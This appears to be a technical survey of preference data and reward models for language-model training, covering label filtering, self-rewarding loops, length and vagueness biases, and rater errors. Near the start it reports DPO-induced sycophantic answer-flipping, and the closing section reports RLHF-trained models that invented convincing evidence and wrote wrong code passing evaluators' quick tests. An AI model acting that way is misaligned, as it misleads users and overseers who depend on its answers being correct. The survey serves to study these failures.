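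DPO also made Olmo 3 7B more likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

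The delta pairs account for most of the increase. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset. Reversing the delta labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues found no example of the behaviour in the data. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and in those both answers handled it properly. But Qwen3 32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairings of models, the log ratio of the two source models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

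Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs did little to reduce the habit, which apparently leaves slight traces in many ordinary answers. Quality checks on individual pairs would probably miss these traces. A developer could more easily test both source models for unwanted habits before generating any answers.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, also question the gains. They took a judged dataset with answers from many models and replaced all the answers with ones from two models at a time. Training on the original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, from 38.75%. The two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also improved with the original data. With answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three of them got worse and the other three improved less or not at all.

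They blame features that identify the source of an answer. Suppose the model behind every chosen answer uses some feature, such as bold text, with probability p_c, and the model behind every rejected answer uses it with probability p_r. Someone who saw only that feature could guess which answer was chosen with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the accuracy is 75%. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. In a varied pool of models, one that often uses bold text writes the chosen answer for some prompts and the rejected answer for others, so part of the effect cancels out.

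Curci and colleagues found differences in length and formatting between chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the answer pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Answer pairs from two OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length but still gave poor training results. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for a pair of OLMo 2 models, and every time for another pair of models.

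They did not retrain without these features, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models they tried. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points rather than 0.8. The judged data remained clearly better.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data on two models. Those models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and had been through only supervised fine-tuning, while Curci and colleagues mostly used smaller models already fully tuned for chat. But OLMo 2 1B had also been through only supervised fine-tuning, and it gained nothing. For now, a developer should test a sample of two-model pairs on the actual policy before generating a full dataset.

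### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its human-checked core

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on them. They wrote no new prompts or answers, and almost all their work went into finding and repairing bad labels.

Human annotators checked a small share of the pairs. For each pair, a model first wrote notes on the task type and what a user would want from an answer. The annotators could then use a search engine, run code or consult other models, but had to make the final decision themselves. For the boiling-point prompt, they would look up the temperature.

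Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues used these checked pairs to direct model judges to the reward model's weak points. In each round, they:

1. Trained a reward model and tested it on the checked pairs. Let p be the probability it gave to the answer people had preferred.
2. Fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool, eight of them if p was 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A p of 0.7 would bring in three.
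3. Had several language models label the new pairs, after showing them similar pairs that people had already labelled.

In the second stage, they processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without collecting more human labels. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also with either the best reward model from the first stage or the model judges. They set the rest aside, and later found that many became useful when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

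Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. A version also trained on the swapped pairs averaged 88.6. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data brought almost no gain, while adding about 290,000 filtered pairs was enough to pass the previous best open model.

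### Models that label data for their successors

*West-of-N* (2024) used a reward model to label new preference pairs, each made of the best and worst of many answers to a prompt. It then trained a new reward model on equal parts of these pairs and the original data. On three datasets, the added pairs improved the new model's accuracy on held-out human preferences about as much as adding more human comparisons did.

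To test how such a process works when it runs for longer without human guidance, Liu and colleagues repeated their eight rounds with only the best reward model and language models to filter the pairs. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 74.2 and had nearly stopped improving by the end. With human guidance, filtering alone reached 79.0. Adding the swapped pairs raised the guided result by 4.0 points, to 83.0, but the unguided one by only 0.3. Without people to check them, the models were apparently much worse at finding labels that really were wrong.

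*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) used one model as both policy and judge. The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them. The developers pair a high-graded answer with a low-graded one, train the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeat the process with the trained model. If training improves the model's grading as well as its answers, the next set of labels should also be better.

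One reason such loops stall is that the answers become too similar. The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · (1 − σ(Δ)) · ( ∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x) )

where Δ is the difference between the implicit rewards. According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers grow closer with every round. The two terms in the last bracket then nearly cancel, and training stops having much effect. If all the candidates say "About 90 °C" in slightly different words, there is little left to learn from comparing them. The proposed remedy is to take the rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and the chosen ones from a later version.

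A loop can also strengthen mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the model's only answers to the boiling-point prompt are 90 °C and 100 °C. If it starts with a probability of 0.6 for the correct one, two rounds raise this to 0.69 and then 0.84. If it starts at 0.4, they lower it to 0.31 and then 0.16. The loop makes the model more consistent, but it makes it more accurate only if the more probable answer was right at the start. A model that writes out explicit grades may notice a mistake, but it still has no outside source of information.

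### What human labels add and what they cost

Human labels improved Skywork's reward model mainly because the annotators had time and tools. In a one-round test, filtering pairs with unguided language models raised the model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. But when Liu and colleagues compared annotation procedures, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on each pair added 1.1, and those who followed the full procedure added 3.2.

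People and models also complement each other. Liu and colleagues had different labellers re-judge their human-checked pairs. People without tools matched 81% of the existing labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Unguided models matched 75% and 63%, and models shown similar human-labelled examples matched 93% and 84%. Annotators with access to models had made the existing labels, so these figures don't prove that guided models are better judges than people.

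Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-checked pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, or roughly 3 to 19 times the price per prompt of Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels. A team of fewer than 20 produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to around 100,000 labels at a total cost of roughly $10,000 to $70,000. The true cost was probably higher, because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

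For planning, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs $0.50, a label from a guided model costs $0.05, and automatic filtering costs $0.01 per pair. Their example budget of $50,000 covers 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided ones, but not the several million filtered pairs they also include. Even so, the relative prices support their approach, in which people check a small core that is then used to guide cheaper labelling.

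The purpose of the labels also matters. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The table shows some of these models' scores on PPE Preference, a benchmark of votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and their average scores across all seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Labelled by | Agreement with users' votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
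| 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | People | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3, 8B version | GPT-4o | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| OLMo 2, 1B version | Model judge | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| All public datasets combined | People and models | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| Skywork's filtered data | People and guided models | 77.3 | 85.8 |

Of the public datasets, the Arena votes produced the reward models that best predicted other votes from the same site, but those models were among the worst on average across benchmarks. Several of the other benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer, and casual voters may not have checked whether the answers were correct. Models trained on the GPT-labelled datasets did better on average but were worse at predicting Arena votes. Training on all the datasets together did not combine the advantages of both.

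### Results from people and results from model judges

Liu and colleagues point out that most reward model benchmarks use labels produced by a model or an automatic process. A reward model trained on similar labels could score well on these benchmarks by sharing the labels' biases. The human votes from Chatbot Arena are a better check. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model predicted them correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

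Liu and colleagues also collected new human judgments. On their held-out set, this reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 74.3% of the time. In a sample of pairs from the automatic second stage, people agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With two of Skywork's earlier reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that the filtering corrected real mistakes, although the judgments came from the team that built the filter.

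The evidence about policies is weaker. Liu and colleagues used their reward model for reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and its average over four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. With an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average rose only to 34.4. But all four benchmarks are graded by language models, usually GPT models, and GPT models also helped label the training data. If the graders and labellers both favour long or heavily formatted answers, the reward model can learn that preference from the labels, and the policy can score higher on the benchmarks by writing such answers.

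## Why long or vague answers can outrank short correct ones

A preference label records which answer was preferred but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward a feature that is only correlated with good answers. If the better answers in a dataset are slightly longer on average, the model may score every long answer a little higher, including padded ones like B.

### How a small imbalance grows

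*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer won in three public preference datasets. The longer answer won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open questions; 59.6% in Stack, where the labels came from upvotes on technical answers; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations with synthetic labels.

In WebGPT's comparisons, raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If a reward model's only input were which of two answers is longer, its Bradley-Terry loss on this data would be lowest when it scored the longer one higher by log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, this small gap multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 10 when β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.1. A policy that began with equal numbers of long and short answers would then write long ones 91% of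 the time. It would match the raters' 56% only if β were 1.

A real reward model reads the whole text, so it could learn what made the longer answers better. Singhal and colleagues found that theirs relied heavily on length instead. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. The researchers also tracked the score gap for each training pair over repeated passes, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. Where the model was confident, the longer answer was usually the one labeled better, and where it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. This reliance on length is plausible because length is easy to detect in any text, while judging whether 90 °C is right takes some physics.

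Reinforcement learning then made the answers longer, raising the average on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Gains among answers of similar length made up only 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD. On Stack they made up 53%, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

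The researchers also trained policies without any reward model, using the formula

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the learned reward model did so in 58%. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. Language models simulated the raters in these comparisons and may themselves have favoured length. Length wasn't the whole explanation, however. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered training away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers.

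### Testing one feature at a time

Long answers tend to contain more lists, technical terms and facts, so a correlation between length and score can't show which feature raised the score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

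They made each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answered a query.
2. GPT-4o rewrote that answer to add the feature, for example by making it more general.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the result to take the feature out again.

The comparison is between the second and third texts. GPT-4o may change other wording whenever it rewrites a text, so comparing the second text with the untouched original would mix those changes with the effect of the feature. For vagueness, the instructions for the third step also asked for roughly the same length, so that neither answer would win on length alone. For the boiling-point prompt, the second text might resemble answer C, and the third answer A with some added explanation.

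Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 queries for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Scientific questions call for specific replies, so for vagueness they used 78 human-written questions about research on language processing and generated 22 similar ones. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers for every feature except vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the answers because the questions often required expertise.

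The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the answer with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. For N pairs, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the answer with the added feature in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Then

skew = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ

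miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ | mᵢ − hᵢ |

Both measures are needed. If a model picks the vague answer in the first two of four pairs and people pick it in the last two, the model and the people each have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3. All four were trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs, which predates the data used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

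On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. On pairs testing vagueness and on those testing jargon, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time, whereas people preferred the longer answer 33.7% of the time.

The reward models had mostly failed to learn people's clear dislike of jargon. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favor it overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%. A model that picked the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, regardless of content, would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs, which is close to the observed rate.

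Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of the feature one answer in each pair contained than the other, and correlated this difference with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The reward model thus tended to prefer the answer with more of a feature, while people slightly tended to prefer the one with less.

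The training labels explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. The preference for vague answers is harder to trace to the labels, because vagueness had about the same correlation with preference in the training data as in the new human judgments, which mostly went against the vague answers.

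The model judges also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness. This matters because the four reward models shared their training data, which makes them closer to one test than four. Still, each figure comes from about 100 short English exchanges, and the people who judged vagueness had designed the study. The vague rewrites also mentioned many aspects of a topic without developing any. Answer C is shorter and plainer than those rewrites, so its advantage could be smaller.

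### Why a broad claim is hard to fault

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalize them less. They did not test this explanation, but a small calculation shows how it could work even if every rater is careful.

Suppose a reward model doesn't know the boiling point at 3,000 metres and must give every answer with a figure the same score. The raters do know it. They follow the intended ranking, preferring a correct figure to a vague reply and a vague reply to a wrong figure. If a share q of the policy's figures are correct, the vague reply loses to a figure in a share q of comparisons and wins the rest. The loss is lowest when the vague reply's score exceeds that of an answer with a figure by

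log( (1 − q) / q )

When 70% of the figures are correct, C's score minus the score of an answer with a figure is −0.85, so answers with a figure rank higher. When only 40% are correct, the difference is +0.41, and the reward model ranks C above every answer with a figure, including A, even though every label it was trained on was correct.

Detailed answers are more likely to contain an error. If each specific claim has a 90% chance of being correct, an answer with five independent claims has a 59% chance of being entirely correct. A rater who looks for errors will therefore find them in many detailed answers but not in a vague one such as "It depends on several factors".

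Ouyang and colleagues list a related fault among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes. The model could give "long hedging answers to simple questions", such as its reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin. They suspected that the instruction to reward humility was partly to blame. If so, the reward model had learned to reward caution on simple questions as well as open ones. They noticed the habit while using the model and did not count how often it occurred. They expected that collecting prompts designed to provoke the fault could greatly reduce it.

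A separate test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fits their suspicion. The researchers told models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated something false with confidence. Someone who relies on the answers may well prefer an uninformative answer to a false one, and C ranks above D for the same reason.

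Hedging and vagueness differ, though, and a reward model can treat them in opposite ways. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is 90 °C" expresses doubt but still gives the figure, while Answer C expresses no doubt and gives no figure. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added openings such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and scored them with five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This bias rewards a policy trained on these models for dropping its expressions of doubt, but not for becoming more specific.

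### Length in newer reward models and judges

No published study appears to have repeated the vagueness and jargon tests on newer models. Length bias has been studied much more, and its direction now varies.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems, because a solution can be longer or shorter and still be correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve each problem 100 times, then took one correct solution and one wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model also expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is original or expanded.

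An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the ordinary solutions but usually preferred the expanded correct one to the wrong one, because it rewarded length. Several newer models more often ranked the wrong solution above the correct one when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. In our example, an older model of this kind might rank B above A, while a newer one might rank D above B.

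Model judges also vary in how strongly they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured this preference in five models when the extra text was filler. On its scale, where zero means no preference, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. A dataset labelled by Llama 3.3 70B would therefore probably contain more labels that favour padding than one labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.

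Researchers now also test for a wider range of biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on cases where style and quality conflict, and it lists length, repetition, formatting, exclamation marks and hedging among the possible biases. One benchmark it uses also tests for a bias towards concreteness. A correction that simply rewarded specific detail could therefore replace one fault with another, since "about 70 °C" is as concrete as "about 90 °C" even if only one is correct.

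### When length and structure help the reader

A preference for longer or more structured answers is sometimes justified. Someone who asks how to repair a bicycle brake may need ten steps, and a numbered list makes them easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on structure support this view. Their reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, the highest skew of any feature. But people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The models agreed with people more on structure than on any other feature, even though skew alone would make it look like the worst bias in the study.

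Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that separates the two cases. A feature is spurious if, once the prompt and the answer's other features are known, it tells us nothing more about the answer's true quality. For length, this means

E[ quality | prompt, other features, length ] = E[ quality | prompt, other features ]

By this standard, the length of the brake instructions is not spurious if it reflects necessary steps that no other listed feature captures. The padding in answer B adds nothing to the correct temperature, so giving B a higher score for it would be a mistake.

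A study can get close to this definition by changing an answer's length in different ways. *Judging the Judges* tested answers padded with filler and answers cut short. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to mark down the filler but still preferred the complete answer to the shortened one. This suggests they were responding to content, whereas a judge that favours the longer text in both cases may be responding to length alone.

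Rewritten pairs need checking too, because a rewrite meant to change only the length may also change the content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds a recommended duration and a stress hormone. A reader could reasonably value those details, so the pair does not test wordiness alone. Human judgments of the same pairs guard against counting a preference for useful details as a bias toward length, because readers will share that preference. The mathematics test of Fein and colleagues needs no such judgments, since a correct solution should beat a wrong one at any length, but it can't show whether a student would have welcomed a longer explanation.

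### Repairs that use rewritten answers

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs in which the biased answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues found existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They added these pairs to the dataset, with the original chosen answer still marked as chosen, and continued training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

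For the boiling-point prompt, they could start with A chosen over D, since neither is vague. GPT-4o would rewrite D into something like C, giving a new pair with A chosen over C. If the faulty reward model scores A at 2 and C at 2.5, the loss on the new pair is 0.97, and training pushes A's score up and C's down with a force of 0.62. If the model already scored C at −0.5, the force would be only 0.08, so the method works mainly on pairs that the bias has affected.

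Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but most of the improvement came from two features. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Added feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
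| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. The repair may have done harm in the case of structure, as one would expect from training a model against a feature that readers like.

General accuracy, as measured by RewardBench, stayed about the same, and a model trained against length, jargon and vagueness together lost about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy's answers would become less vague. The new pairs could also weaken the lower half of our ranking, because they train the model to score vague answers lower and none of them trains it to prefer C to D. A developer who wants to keep that order should add pairs in which a vague answer beats a false one. Kim, Oh and Lee apply the counterfactual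 approach to length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, using pairs designed to separate an answer's content from its wordiness.

These repairs require the developer to know which bias to look for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the qualities that should matter. For each prompt, a language model lists these qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, as a rubric. It then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. For the quality "gives the requested temperature", degrading answer A would produce something like C, and A would be marked as chosen over C. Improving C would add the 90 °C, and the improved version would be marked as chosen over C.

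Srivastava and colleagues also add tied pairs. They place two existing answers under an unrelated prompt, such as a question about who wrote a novel, and label them equally good. Neither A nor C answers that question, so the reward model should not prefer either for its length, tone or figures. With Δ as the difference between their scores, the loss for a tied pair is

loss = −½ · ( log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) )

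It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises as they move apart in either direction. The researchers kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or ranked with low confidence.

They trained on UltraFeedback and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write the rubrics and the rewrites. For a Bradley-Terry model built on Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier method, which adds pairs using answers taken from other prompts, reached 83.5%. Most of the gain over that method came from safety questions. On the harder chat questions, the new model scored 65.8%, better than the ordinary model's 58.9% but below the earlier method's 69.2%. On the easier ones, it scored one point lower than the ordinary model.

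Srivastava and colleagues also tested a pairwise version on inputs changed in 23 ways, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. It was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of them. This is good evidence that the reward model depends less on surface features in general. None of these tests measured vagueness separately, so it remains uncertain how much the method would help A against C.

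### Correcting for length

A developer can also remove the length imbalance from the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of what that reward model had learned was apparently a preference for longer answers. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

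The best result was on Stack. Balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 70% to 61.9%, yet simulated raters preferred the policy trained with the balanced reward model over the one trained with the standard model in 57% of comparisons. The preferred policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting policy. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy and still train a better policy, if part of its accuracy came from a shortcut.

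A length penalty subtracts points for each token during reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, answers became shorter, but simulated raters preferred them to the standard policy's answers only 44% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a penalty with newer models. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and the reward

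r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

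Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models already tend to score expressions of doubt low, and because these expressions make an answer longer, a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. For the boiling-point prompt, the penalty would lower the score of the padded answer B. It would barely separate A from C, which are about equally short, and it would favour D, the shortest answer.

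Other corrections change the score more selectively. Fein and colleagues looked for the direction in the reward model's hidden state that separates expanded solutions from ordinary ones. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the hidden state for an answer, they replace h with

h − (p · h) p

before the final layer computes the score. This reduced the length bias in both older and newer reward models without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve to the relation between length and score, which need not be a straight line. When the corrected model labelled pairs for DPO, the chosen and rejected answers were closer in length than with other methods.

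Correcting reward scores for length can work across prompts but fail when developers use the scores to choose among answers to one prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the new correlation with length was stronger than the original one.

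They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. The same repaired reward model can have either result, depending on which policy a developer trains with it. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend using the repaired model to train at least two starting policies, or to select among their answers, and then measuring correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. For the boiling-point prompt, a developer would draw new answers after the repair and count how many are padded, how many give no figure, and how many confidently state a wrong one.

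## When raters are mistaken or disagree

A reward model that learned exactly what its raters preferred, without any shortcuts that favour padding or vagueness, would still score answer D above answer A if most raters preferred D. More labels from the same raters would not change that order.

Random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that raters share. If raters occasionally click the wrong answer, the score gap between A and D shrinks, but A stays ahead, and extra labels make the estimate more precise. Shared mistakes bias the scores in the same direction, so extra labels don't average them out.

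### Confident wording hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers were told to mark the errors, checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

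| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported about one factual error for every eleven that the researchers found in authoritative answers, but more than one for every two in cautious answers. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per tone, so the true difference in error rates is uncertain. Cautious answers were also shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most.

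Crowdworkers may form an overall impression first and judge the details by it. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer under a prompt it was not written for, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, although its facts had not changed. A separate group scored answers for overall quality. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did, and assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68.

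Answer D, "100 °C, as always", is about as assertive as an answer can be. Suppose a share k of raters know that the boiling point falls with altitude and always prefer A. The rest go by impression, and 60% of them pick D. Answer A then wins a share of comparisons equal to

k + 0.4 · (1 − k)

which is above one half only if k is above 1/6. If 30% of raters know the physics, A wins 58% of comparisons and the best score gap is 0.32 in its favour. If only 10% know it, A wins 46%, and a perfectly trained reward model scores D higher by 0.16.

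Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-rewarded annotators, or several annotators per answer. Adding annotators helps only if enough of them know or check the facts. In the example where k is 0.1, a majority vote among many raters would choose D almost every time.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

Reinforcement learning can worsen this problem because it makes any wording that earns approval more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people become worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after this training.

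In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, which had learned either from people's verdicts on such arguments or from Chatbot Arena votes. In a second task, a coding model earned a reward for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests imitated the quick checks people run.

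Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The students could run the programs on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
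|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' comments help explain why. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong choice. The trained coding model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less often.

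The same training could make answer D more convincing without making it any truer. A policy might add that water boils at 100 degrees on the Celsius scale. A hurried rater could take this as proof, because it is nearly true at sea level.

However, the experiment had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the experiment's code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The policy usually could not find the right answer, and the reward models could not recognize it, so they could reward little except persuasive argument.

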